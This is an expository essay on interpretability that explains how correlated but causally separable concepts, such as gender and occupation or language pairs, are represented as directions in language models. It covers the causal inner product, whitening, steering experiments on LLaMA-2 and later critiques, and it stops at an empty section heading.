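# Correlated but causally separable concepts in language model representations

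## Correlated in text, yet free to vary separately

Two concepts are correlated but causally separable when they tend to occur together in text but either could change without the other. Gender and occupation are the usual example. English sentences about nurses are more often about women than men, but a sentence can also be about a male nurse. Other examples are a language and the culture of its speakers, the harmfulness of a request and a refusal to answer it, and the truth of a statement and the likelihood that somebody writes it down.

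Such pairs matter to interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside an AI model produce its output. Researchers commonly treat a concept as a direction in the space of vectors a model computes with, and they try to read, strengthen or delete the concept by operating on that direction. This works cleanly only if separate concepts have separate directions. But a language model learns its concepts from text in which many of them occur together, and researchers usually look for the directions using text with the same correlations.

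### How a model scores the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every token on a fixed list of possible continuations. Tokens are words or pieces of words, though for most purposes here it is fine to think of them as words. LLaMA-2, a Meta model used in much of this research, has a list of 32,000 tokens.

The model first turns the context x into a vector, that is, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the version of LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters). This is the context vector, λ(x). The model also holds one vector of the same length for each possible next word y, the output word vector γ(y). To score a word, it takes the inner product of the two vectors: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and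 divides by the sum over all words:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every word y′ on the list.

The sum is the same whichever word one asks about, so it drops out of a comparison between two words:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

A word that scores one point higher than another is e (about 2.7) times as probable. The context affects the choice between "king" and "queen" only through the difference between their output word vectors.

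### Concepts, pairs and directions

The idea that concepts might be directions is an old observation about word vectors, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) made precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the output. Intuitively, it is anything about the text that one could change in isolation, such as its language or the sex of the person it describes. They consider only concepts with two values and order those values, so that W = 0 means male, W = 1 means female, and a direction has a meaningful sign. Binary labels simplify gender, which is not binary. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) lists this among its limitations, and it applies to nearly all work on gender directions.

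A counterfactual pair consists of two words or texts that differ in only one concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". If the model treats the concept uniformly, the difference γ(queen) − γ(king) should be parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man) and to the differences for all other such pairs, and their shared direction is the concept direction. Real differences are only roughly parallel, so Park and colleagues estimate the direction by averaging them, using 11 pairs for male to female and 46 for English to French. Of the 27 concepts they tried on LLaMA-2, only the relation of a thing to its part ("bus" and "seats") seemed to have no such direction.

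A single word pair is weak evidence about which concept it represents. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and as neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over many pairs helps, since "man" and "woman" share the gender difference but not the card difference. Some concepts, such as untruth, have no word pairs to average. Nguyen and Leng note that "The earth is flat" is untrue, although no single word in it is untrue.

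Linear probes and steering are two other common ways of tying a concept to a direction. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher fits to a model's internal vectors to detect a concept. Given many context vectors labelled "male" or "female", fitting finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and those weights are themselves a vector. In steering, the researcher adds a concept direction to the context vector and observes the output. For the context "Long live the", LLaMA-2's most probable next word was "king". When Park and colleagues added a small multiple of the male-to-female direction, "Queen" became the most probable, and with a larger multiple "king" fell out of the top five. Across a set of such contexts, the same intervention left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, as it should, since capitalisation has nothing to do with gender.

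Reading a concept is different from steering it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but the rest of the model may not use it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates the two claims. One test, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, is to find a direction with a probe, remove it, and measure how much worse the model performs.

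### A thousand sentences about nurses and engineers

Suppose we have 1,000 sentences about people at work, each about a man or a woman who is either a nurse or an engineer. The counts are invented for illustration.

| | Nurse | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Male | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 sentences about women, 400 are about nurses, so P(nurse | female) = 0.8. Of the 500 sentences about men, 100 are about nurses, so P(nurse | male) = 0.2. Two concepts are correlated in a body of data when the value of one changes the probability of the other. Gender and occupation are therefore strongly correlated in these sentences.

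The usual correlation coefficient measures the strength of this association. With female coded as W = 1 and nurse as Z = 1, it is the difference between how often the two values occur together and how often they would by chance, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Female nurses make up 0.4 of the sentences, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected by chance. Each standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficient is (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.6. Because both concepts split the data in half, this equals the difference between the two conditional probabilities, 0.8 − 0.2.

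A rule that ignored every "he", "she" and first name and answered "female" for each nurse would be right 800 times in 1,000. A probe trained to find gender in these sentences can therefore score better by using occupation, and the fitting procedure does not discourage this. Park and colleagues describe the same problem with language and gender. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up gender, whereas a direction built from pairs such as "king" and "roi" would not. The part of an estimated direction that comes from a correlated concept is called leakage.

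### What causal separability requires

Gender and occupation are correlated in the table's sentences, but they don't have to go together, since 200 of the sentences are about male nurses or female engineers. Causal separability formalizes the idea that one concept can vary without the other.

Park and colleagues call two concepts W and Z causally separable if Y(W = w, Z = z), the output that would result from setting W to w and Z to z, is well defined for every combination of w and z. Two binary concepts have four combinations. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because each combination has a word: "king" (male, English), "queen" (female, English), "roi" (male, French) and "reine" (female, French). Either concept can be changed while the other stays fixed.

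English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable. Let W be 0 for English and 1 for French, and let Z be 0 for English and 1 for Russian. Setting both to 0 gives an English word. Setting both to 1 would require a word that is both French and Russian, and the mixed settings would require a word that is both English and French or both English and Russian. Three of the four combinations are therefore impossible, however much text there is.

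Concepts in a hierarchy also cannot vary separately. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) discusses the example of "animal" and "mammal", which cannot vary freely because every mammal is an animal.

Other authors define the same term slightly differently, which affects which pairs count. The 2023 definition adapts an earlier one from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which concerns models that generate pictures from text. Under the earlier definition, two concepts are separable if the picture splits into a part that depends only on the first concept, a part that depends only on the second, and a remainder that depends on neither. Wang and colleagues give species (deer or human) and sex as a pair that fails. The visible marks of sex differ between the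 species (antlers are a sign of sex in deer but not in people), so no part of the picture shows sex independently of species. When they tried to edit one of these concepts alone, their method failed, as the theory predicts. The pair would pass the later definition, which considers only combinations, because all four exist and English has a word for each: "stag", "doe", "man" and "woman".

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead defines two concepts as separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. This definition admits pairs that the combination test excludes. Apart from coincidences of spelling, no Italian or Portuguese word is also a French or Spanish word, so Italian-to-Portuguese and French-to-Spanish are inseparable by the combination test. The paper nonetheless describes Italian-to-Portuguese as causally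 separable in its comparison of French and Spanish texts. Here, "separable" refers to the combination test unless otherwise stated.

### Separable does not mean independent

Two concepts are statistically independent in a body of data if their frequencies satisfy P(W = w, Z = z) = P(W = w) × P(Z = z) for every combination of values. For binary concepts, this is equivalent to zero correlation. In the invented table, independence would require 250 sentences in each cell.

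Two concepts W and Z are not independent if values w and z each occur in the data but cannot occur together. In that case, P(W = w, Z = z) is zero whereas P(W = w) × P(Z = z) is greater than zero, but independence requires these to be equal. For example, in a mixed list of English, French and Russian words, learning that a word is French reduces the probability that it is Russian to zero. Concepts that are independent, and whose values all occur, must therefore be separable.

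Correlated concepts can still be separable, as the table of nurses and engineers shows. Every cell has sentences in it, even though the correlation is 0.6. Raising the two large cells to 499 and cutting the two small ones to 1 would increase the correlation to 0.996 without changing separability. A single sensible sentence about a male nurse is enough to show that the combination makes sense, but the absence of such sentences from a corpus is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

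Researchers who analyze observational data in other fields make the same distinction when they check that every group includes some people with each exposure under study. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes deterministic gaps, where a combination is impossible (a person born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy), from stochastic ones, where a possible combination happens to be missing or rare in the sample. The absence of a word that is both French and Russian is a deterministic gap, while the absence of male nurses from a small collection of sentences would be a stochastic one.

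Even when a combination of concepts is missing from the data only by chance, a method that learns from the data cannot use it. Suppose a dataset contains only 500 female nurses and 500 male engineers. The labels "female" and "nurse" then mark exactly the same sentences, so any procedure that uses only the labels and sentences must return the same direction for both concepts, whatever the model does inside. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, without further assumptions, no model can separate two concepts that are completely correlated in the data, but that even a couple of examples in which they diverge make separation possible in theory. Whether a method can separate them in practice is an empirical question.

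### What gets sampled

Unlike separability, correlation depends on the dataset and how it was collected. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then made the correlation between, for example, positive sentiment and the science domain as strong as they liked by repeating sentences that had both, without changing what "positive" or "science" means.

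For language models, the most important choice is whether to sample words from running text or from the vocabulary list, where each word appears once. In a vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", one of the two English words is female and so is one of the two French words, so gender and language are uncorrelated. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper archive contains 300 occurrences of "king", 300 of "queen", 320 of "roi" and 80 of "reine". Half of the English occurrences are female but only a fifth of the French ones, so the correlation between female and French is about −0.3.

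Park and colleagues rely on this difference. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept tells us little about the value of a causally separable one. For example, knowing that a word is French tells us next to nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. In a footnote, they limit this assumption to the vocabulary and concede that separable concepts may well have non-causal correlations in natural text. Their framework is therefore compatible with the correlations in the table of nurses and engineers, because it measures over the vocabulary rather than over text. The assumption about the vocabulary could still be false for a given pair of concepts.

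The correlation between gender and occupation can be measured in at least three populations, which are the workforce, the text people write about it, and the text a model produces. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) estimates who does which job from US labor statistics, then examines Wikipedia and Reddit, both common sources of training text, and Wikipedia-style text that the model Llama 2 wrote. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the 2025 labor statistics for 15 occupations, including nurse and engineer, with how often a base model (one that has had no training as an assistant) infers that a person is female. The correlation need not be the same in all three populations, so a claim that gender and occupation "are correlated" is incomplete without saying which data it describes.

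### Where gender and occupation strain the definition

The definition applies as easily to some occupations as it does to languages. If the two occupations are monarch and actor, "king", "queen", "actor" and "actress" cover the four combinations of gender and occupation with one word each. The pair "actor" and "actress" is also one of the 11 used to estimate the gender direction in LLaMA-2.

"Nurse" and "engineer" are harder cases. Park and colleagues assume that the output word alone determines the value of the concept, as "king" determines male. "Nurse" does not specify a gender, and English has no single word for a male nurse. Under a strict reading, Y(male, nurse) therefore has no value among single words, and gender and occupation would be as inseparable as French and Russian. That cannot be the intended result, because the combination makes sense and can be expressed in two words. The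 list of tokens creates other gaps that have even less to do with meaning. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no output vector and cannot be used in a pair.

The natural fix is to compare texts instead of words. *CausaLM* (2020) pairs each example with a handmade copy in which only the person's gender differs, which is easy to do for nurses and engineers. Park and colleagues also pair contexts, for example "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They require the two contexts to give different probabilities to the values of the target concept and the same probabilities to every concept separable from it.

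Correlation makes that condition hard to meet. The texts "He went back to work as a" and "She went back to work as a" differ only in gender. But a model that has learned the frequencies in the table will give "nurse" a higher probability after the second, so the swap also changes occupation and the pair does not qualify. Park and colleagues note that suitable prompt pairs are hard to find in practice, and they build their steering directions from word pairs instead.

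In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the image generator Stable Diffusion drew men almost every time for the prompt "a portrait of a mathematician". When they replaced only the part of the prompt's representation that concerned sex with the corresponding part for "person", it drew a mixture of male and female mathematicians. In another test, they averaged the representations of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" within that same part and got androgynous figures. The evidence for both edits is sets of sample pictures, and an image generator is not a language model, but in this case a strong correlation in the output did not prevent separate control of each concept.

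"The gender direction" can therefore mean different things in different papers. Lee and colleagues contrast studies of whether "king" turns into "queen" with studies of gender bias in sentences such as one beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". They want researchers to name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data whenever they make a claim about a linear representation. The location matters because Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer, the context vector just before the softmax, while most successful probing and steering happens in the middle layers.

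### Three possible answers

Suppose a model trained on text like that in the table has one direction for female and another for nurse. If the directions are orthogonal, moving the context vector along the gender direction would not change the odds of "nurse" against "engineer". If they overlap, each step towards female would also be a smaller step towards nurse. It may also be impossible to tell from the available evidence which is true.

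Complete correlation in the data is one way to end up in that last position, but it can also happen however good the data are. Multiplying every output word vector by the same invertible matrix, and every context vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all the inner products between contexts and words unchanged. The model therefore assigns the same probabilities, but the angle between "female" and "nurse" can change. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not fix the angle. Whether two concepts are orthogonal therefore depends on how angles are measured. Park and colleagues propose using the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal by definition.

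When researchers call two concepts entangled, they may mean either that the concepts' directions overlap or that steering one also changes the other. Mueller and colleagues found that these two properties often do not occur together. In small models and on artificially simple sentences, steering with a feature that responded to only one concept still shifted several others.

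## The inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal

### Why training does not fix the angle

A toy model with four words and made-up two-dimensional vectors shows how the angle between two concept directions can change while every prediction stays the same.

| Word | Original vector | Slanted vector | Score in one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
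| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | −1 |

In the original vectors, going from "king" to "queen" or from "roi" to "reine" adds (1, 0), so that is the male-to-female direction. Going from English to French adds (0, 1). The two directions are at right angles. The word vectors' inner products with the context vector (1, −2) are the scores in the last column, which give "queen" a probability of about 0.64.

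Suppose we replace each word vector (a, b) with (a + b, b). The gender direction is still (1, 0), but the language direction becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. Suppose we also replace each context vector (p, q) with (p, q − p), so that (1, −2) becomes (1, −3). The score of "roi" is then 1 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −2, as before. The score of every word in every context is also unchanged, because (a + b)p + b(q − p) = ap + bq. The training loss is therefore the same for the square arrangement and the slanted one.

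Steering depends on the products between context vectors and word vectors, which, unlike angles, stay the same under the change of coordinates. In the slanted version, adding the gender direction (1, 0) to the context raises both "queen" and "roi" by one point relative to "king", so the text drifts towards French. Adding (1, −1) instead raises "queen" by one point and leaves "roi" level with "king". Both versions therefore have a vector that changes only gender, but in the slanted version that vector isn't the difference between "queen" and "king".

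### The construction

The angle between two vectors depends on the choice of inner product. The model scores words with the ordinary dot product, but more general inner products first multiply one of the vectors by a fixed matrix M: ⟨u, v⟩ = u · (M v). M must be symmetric and must give every nonzero vector a positive length.

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one for which ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩ = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable, where γ_W is the direction for W among the output word vectors. Two concepts are causally separable if all combinations of their values make sense. Separable concepts are orthogonal under a causal inner product by definition, so this cannot be an experimental finding. The existence of such an inner product is weak evidence about a model, because any set of linearly independent directions is orthogonal under some inner product xᵀMy, and 27 directions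 in a space of 4,096 dimensions will almost always be linearly independent. An experiment can test whether a method for choosing M without the concept labels makes separable concepts orthogonal.

Their recipe starts from the assumption that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, which they state in terms of steering directions. Draw a word uniformly at random, and measure how far its vector extends along the steering direction for W and along the steering direction for Z. If W and Z are separable, the two measurements are independent. (The proof only needs them to be uncorrelated.)

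The formula follows in a few steps. Suppose there are as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, d of them, and that their directions g₁, …, g_d form a basis. Every word vector, after subtracting the average of all word vectors, is then a sum z₁g₁ + … + z_d g_d, where z_k is the amount of concept k in that word. The assumption is that these amounts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Write Cov(γ) for the covariance matrix of the word vectors and Cov(z) for that of the amounts. Some matrix algebra gives

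g_j · Cov(γ)⁻¹ g_k = the entry in row j and column k of Cov(z)⁻¹

If the amounts are uncorrelated, Cov(z) is diagonal, and so is its inverse. Any two different concept directions are then orthogonal under M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Park and colleagues use this inner product, ⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov(γ)⁻¹ v. It equals the ordinary inner product after whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the word vectors have equal variance in every direction.

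In the toy model, the slanted word vectors have variances 0.5 and 0.25 and covariance 0.25. The inverse of that covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Under the inner product it defines, the gender direction (1, 0) and the language direction (1, 1) are orthogonal, as they are in the original coordinates. Multiplying the gender direction by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1), the vector that steered gender alone. Park and colleagues prove that, in general, a causal inner product converts a concept's word direction into its steering direction. They use this result because, they note, it is hard to find pairs of prompts that give the steering direction directly.

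The assumption does not determine M completely. M is specified by d(d − 1)/2 + d numbers, and requiring orthogonality fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. That leaves d free, which is 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to one. The choice does not affect whether separable concepts are orthogonal, but it affects the other angles. In the toy model, going from "king" to "reine" changes both gender and language. If the two concepts have equal weight, that direction makes an angle of 45 degrees with gender. If gender has three times the weight, the angle is 30 degrees. The size of the overlap between two concepts that are not separable is therefore partly a matter of convention.

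### What the LLaMA-2 experiments test

Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts. They took 22 of these from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs for testing analogies, and added four language contrasts and one contrast between common and rare synonyms ("bad" and "terrible"). Ten of the concepts are changes of verb form, such as "accept" to "accepts". Each concept has between 4 and 63 word pairs.

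They found that every concept except the thing-to-part relation has a direction. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and measured how well the left-out pair lined up with it. For the other 26 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random pairs of words did. This result does not depend on whether different concepts are orthogonal.

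They then drew a heatmap of the inner products between all concept directions, scaled so that 1 means parallel and 0 means orthogonal. Most of the cells are close to zero. The exceptions form blocks, one for the verb forms and one for the languages, which contain pairs of concepts that are not separable. English-to-French overlaps with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, but is nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish. Simple geometry would produce this pattern. For example, if French, German and Spanish were three equally distant points, the directions from French to German and from French to Spanish would be two sides of an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of 0.5. Capitalization also overlaps with every language contrast except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules while German capitalizes all nouns.

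Surprisingly, the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. It did worse on a few, notably the contrast between common and rare words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect the concepts' meanings, but the whitened one still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's training may happen to favour word vectors that spread evenly in all directions. They note that Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words, which may give the origin of its space a meaning.

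In an appendix, they check the vocabulary assumption by measuring all 32,000 word vectors along two steering directions at a time. The measurements for gender and for English-to-French are uncorrelated, while those for two overlapping verb forms are correlated. This adds no evidence beyond the heatmap, because they compute the steering directions by multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which makes the correlation between the two sets of measurements algebraically identical to the corresponding cell of the heatmap. An independent check would need steering directions from another source.

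The steering test has a similar limitation. Park and colleagues ran it on 15 contexts for which "king" was the most probable next word, such as "Arthur was a legendary", and tried four doses of each vector. The gender vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing those of "King" against "king". The capitalization vector moved "King" and not "queen", and the French-to-Spanish vector barely changed either. In the last layer, though, adding a vector changes the log-odds between two words by the same amount in every context, so all 15 contexts show the same shift, which one could compute from the word vectors without running the model on any text. The context does affect whether the target word becomes the most probable next word. For "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" came first only at the two largest doses of the gender vector. For "In a monarchy, the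 ruler is usually a", the same two doses put "woman" first and "queen" second.

An experiment with Wikipedia text is more independent, because it uses context vectors that play no part in the formula. Park and colleagues found that the French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from 35 word pairs, separated French contexts from Spanish ones, and that the male-to-female direction did not. That is good evidence for a language direction that carries little information about gender. It is weaker evidence about strongly correlated concepts, and none of the 27 concepts is an occupation.

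### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal too

Most of the near-zero cells in the heatmap would be there even if the concepts were meaningless, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average, and its typical size is 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096.

Whitening strengthens the tendency of high-dimensional vectors to be nearly orthogonal. After whitening, any 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, trained or not, have a typical pairwise inner product of at most about 0.015 of their average squared length. Concept directions are averages of differences between such vectors, so directions built from two unrelated word lists should also be nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this objection to research on categories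 and hierarchies of concepts, and calls the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Lee and colleagues credit the observation about random concepts to Golechha and Nandi (2024), and think it also weakens the original claim about separable concepts.

The objection seems correct about the near-zero cells, which the theory predicts but which one would also expect without it. The contrast with Gemma's ordinary inner product doesn't help much either, since whitening would bring these cells closer to zero whether or not the vocabulary assumption was true. But the objection does not explain the alignment of word pairs within a concept, the blocks of overlapping concepts, or the Wikipedia result.

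According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues responded in their later work on hierarchies with a test that random vectors fail. If "mammal" is a kind of "animal", the vector for "mammal" should be the vector for "animal" plus an extra part orthogonal to it. The measured cosine between these two parts was close to zero, but it was not when a random vector replaced "animal". Lee and colleagues find this unconvincing. A random vector is nearly orthogonal to "mammal", so subtracting it from "mammal" leaves a vector that points partly away from the random vector, simply because the random vector has nonzero length.

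Another reason to want a stricter control is that nesting can produce the result by itself. Suppose that whitening has made the word vectors exactly orthogonal, with length 1, and that a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. Any nine words can then serve as a category, and any three of them as a subcategory. The average of the three has an inner product of 1/9 with the average of the nine, and the squared length of the average of the nine is also 1/9. The difference between the two averages is therefore orthogonal to the larger category's vector, even if the words have nothing in common. An informative control would keep the nesting and shuffle which words belong to which category.

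A different kind of control tests whether the particular covariance matrix matters. A covariance matrix consists of a set of perpendicular axes and the variance along each one. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) kept the variances and replaced the axes with random ones. To carry concept directions from one language to another, they whitened each language's space with either the real or the scrambled matrix, then found the rotation that best matched the two spaces. They compared each transported direction with the one they had measured in the target language. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, whitening beat rotation alone 50.3% of the time with the real matrix and 51.0% of the time with the scrambled one.

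This is only weak evidence against the idea that the covariance captures something about meaning. Neither version did better than chance, so whitening showed no benefit that the real axes could explain. The task also involved transferring directions between languages, which the original theory does not cover.

In all 17 of their models, Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions computed from the final layer's internal vectors lay disproportionately along axes where the output word vectors vary little, while differences between output word vectors lay disproportionately along axes where they vary a lot. Park and colleagues' formula should produce a tilt of this kind, because multiplying a word direction by the inverse covariance shrinks its components along high-variance axes and enlarges the rest. But other relationships between internal vectors and output word vectors could produce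 the same tilt, so it doesn't confirm the formula.

### Which pairs of languages deviate

Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening can make unrelated directions nearly orthogonal, and they study the pairs that are not. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). Pairing these gives 28 language contrasts, and they added three other concepts, including gender. They report results mainly for Qwen3-4B and repeated the analysis on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

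The 28 contrasts form 378 pairs, of which 168 share a language, as English-to-French and French-to-German do. These should overlap for the same reason as in LLaMA-2. The interesting pairs are the 210 with no language in common. Marinov and colleagues found that most of these were nearly orthogonal, and that the exceptions tended to involve related languages. German contrasts also overlapped with capitalization, as they had in LLaMA-2.

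The pattern also appeared in running text. The Italian-to-Portuguese direction partly separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish, although neither language is in the contrast, and the gender direction did not. Random vectors would not be expected to overlap more for related languages than for unrelated ones, so the greater overlap between related languages is better evidence of structure than a heatmap full of zeros. The kind of structure is less clear, because related languages share spellings and pieces of words, and Marinov and colleagues say that some of the overlap may come from such surface features. They also had to use Google Translate for the word pairs in four of the languages, and all eight languages use the Latin alphabet. Their evidence for the pattern comes mostly from reading the heatmaps.

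Steering the models by adding a language direction shifted the odds between word pairs as expected, and adding more of it shifted them further. The effect on the text the models generated was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the words split into tokens.

Marinov and colleagues also report that the four languages of a family form the corners of a tetrahedron. The objection about high dimensions applies here too, since almost any four points form a tetrahedron. The distances between the corners are more informative, because linguistically closer languages sit closer together, which we wouldn't expect of four arbitrary points.

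### Estimating directions without word pairs

The formula works only for concepts that pairs of single-token words can express. Nguyen and Leng removed this restriction. They start with pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, run both through the model, and subtract one internal vector from the other. Each difference is a noisy sample of the concept direction. To combine the samples, they assume that the normalized differences follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density at a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the samples cluster around it. The log-likelihood of a set of samples is κ times μ · (the sum of the samples), plus a term that does not involve μ. The most likely μ therefore points along the sum of the samples, so the method scales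 every difference to the same length and adds them up. It is called SAND, for "sum of activation-based normalized differences".

The choice of geometry affects how the lengths of the difference vectors are measured. Nguyen and Leng tried ordinary length and, following Park and colleagues, a length based on the covariance of the word vectors. On LLaMA-2 chat models, the two versions gave very similar directions for truthfulness and for utility (how good a situation is for someone), and both were close to a plain difference of means. Nguyen and Leng attribute this to the covariance, which stretches all directions by similar amounts in LLaMA-2. That fits with Park and colleagues' finding that the ordinary inner product already works fairly well on LLaMA-2. But the two versions are also similar by construction, because both add up the same difference vectors and the choice of length only changes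 how much weight each one gets. The agreement would be more informative on a model like Gemma, where the geometry makes a visible difference.

Nguyen and Leng repeated the king, queen and King test on LLaMA-2-7B with the same 15 contexts. Their gender and capitalization directions moved the odds as expected, and their French-to-Spanish direction had a minimal effect. Principal component analysis, a common alternative that finds the direction along which the differences vary most, gave vectors that moved gender and capitalization the wrong way and a French-to-Spanish vector that pushed towards capital letters. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, accuracy averaged 62.3% over three models with the SAND direction and 60.7% with the principal component.

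A concept in this framework is just a unit vector. The framework does not define separability or require the texts in a pair to differ in only one thing. This flexibility lets it give a direction for truthfulness, which word pairs cannot. But it gives no reason to expect the directions of separable concepts to be orthogonal, and each direction will also reflect anything else that consistently differs between the two sets of texts.

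### Does the vocabulary assumption hold for gender and occupation?

If the assumption fails, the formula overcorrects, because it treats a correlation between concepts in the vocabulary as a distortion of the space. Suppose a model has directions for female and nurse, and steering can change each without the other. Suppose also that female words in its vocabulary are more often nursing words, with a correlation of 0.6, as in the invented sentences about nurses and engineers. With only these two concepts, the formula gives a cosine of −0.6 between the directions. Its steering vector for female would also push the text away from nursing, by 0.6 points for every point it pushes toward female.

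A correlation that strong over the whole vocabulary seems unlikely, because job titles are a small part of any token list. If 100 of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens were job words three standard deviations from the mean along both the gender and the occupation directions, they would add only about 0.03 to the correlation. So the assumption could be roughly true for gender and occupation even if every job word were strongly associated with one sex.

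Finding the occupation direction is harder. The output vector for "nurse" has to give high scores in contexts that are more often about women, so the difference between "nurse" and "engineer" may well contain some gender. Whitening would not remove it, because a gender lean in a few dozen words barely affects the covariance of the whole vocabulary. The heatmap would then show an overlap between gender and occupation. This could mean either that the formula failed to make two separable concepts orthogonal, or that "nurse" and "engineer" are not a proper counterfactual pair because they differ in gender as well as occupation.

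Some job words avoid this. Averaging the difference between "king" and "actor" with the difference between "queen" and "actress" cancels any gender component that the pairs share, and leaves a direction from monarch to actor. One could then check whether this direction is orthogonal to the male-to-female direction. English has few such sets of words, though, and they don't include the jobs people usually mean when they discuss gender bias.

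Testing the assumption itself would require a gender steering direction that is not derived from the covariance. Nguyen and Leng's method could produce one from pairs of contexts such as "He went back to work as a" and "She went back to work as a". But swapping the pronoun also changes which occupation the model expects, so the difference between the two context vectors would also have an occupation component.

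## What next-word training does with correlated concepts

### A derivation from the softmax formula

A correlation between gender and occupation can appear in the context vectors, as it does when swapping a pronoun changes the probabilities a model assigns to different jobs. It may also appear in the output word vectors, depending on the next-word probabilities in each context. The derivation below uses only the softmax formula.

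Suppose English had one word for each combination of gender and occupation, and call these words FN (female nurse), FE (female engineer), MN (male nurse) and ME (male engineer). Suppose also that both concepts have exact directions. Then γ(FN) − γ(MN) is parallel to γ(FE) − γ(ME), and γ(FN) − γ(FE) is parallel to γ(MN) − γ(ME). A four-sided figure with both pairs of opposite sides parallel is a parallelogram, so the opposite sides are also equal in length, and

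γ(FN) − γ(FE) − γ(MN) + γ(ME) = 0

Taking the inner product with a context vector λ(x) turns these differences into logarithms of probability ratios:

log [P(FN | x) × P(ME | x) / (P(FE | x) × P(MN | x))] = 0

The left side is the log odds ratio, which is zero when the odds of nurse versus engineer are the same for women as for men. So if both concepts have exact directions, gender and occupation are independent among these four words in every context.

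Text as a whole can still show a correlation if contexts differ. Suppose half of all contexts give "female" and "nurse" a probability of 0.887 each, independently, and the other half give them 0.113 each. FN then has a probability of about 0.79 in the first half and 0.01 in the second, and ME has the reverse. The two mixed words have a probability of 0.1 in both halves. The averages over all contexts are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, as in the invented sentences about nurses and engineers. The correlation is 0.6 overall but zero within each context. It comes entirely from the context vectors, because those with a high gender score also tend to have a high occupation score.

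Now suppose instead that a single context, such as "My neighbour is a", leaves both concepts open, and that the right probabilities in that context are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The log odds ratio is ln(0.16 / 0.01) = ln 16, or about 2.77, which no exact parallelogram can give. Neither concept can have an exact direction, even on its own. For example, the context's inner product with the gender direction would have to be positive because women are more likely among nurses, but negative because men are more likely among engineers. The best a parallelogram can do is to give each word a probability of 0.25, which adds about 0.19 nats (the loss measured in natural logarithms) to the training loss each time such a context occurs. Training can avoid this extra loss by moving the word vectors away from an exact parallelogram.

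### Concepts linked in a graph

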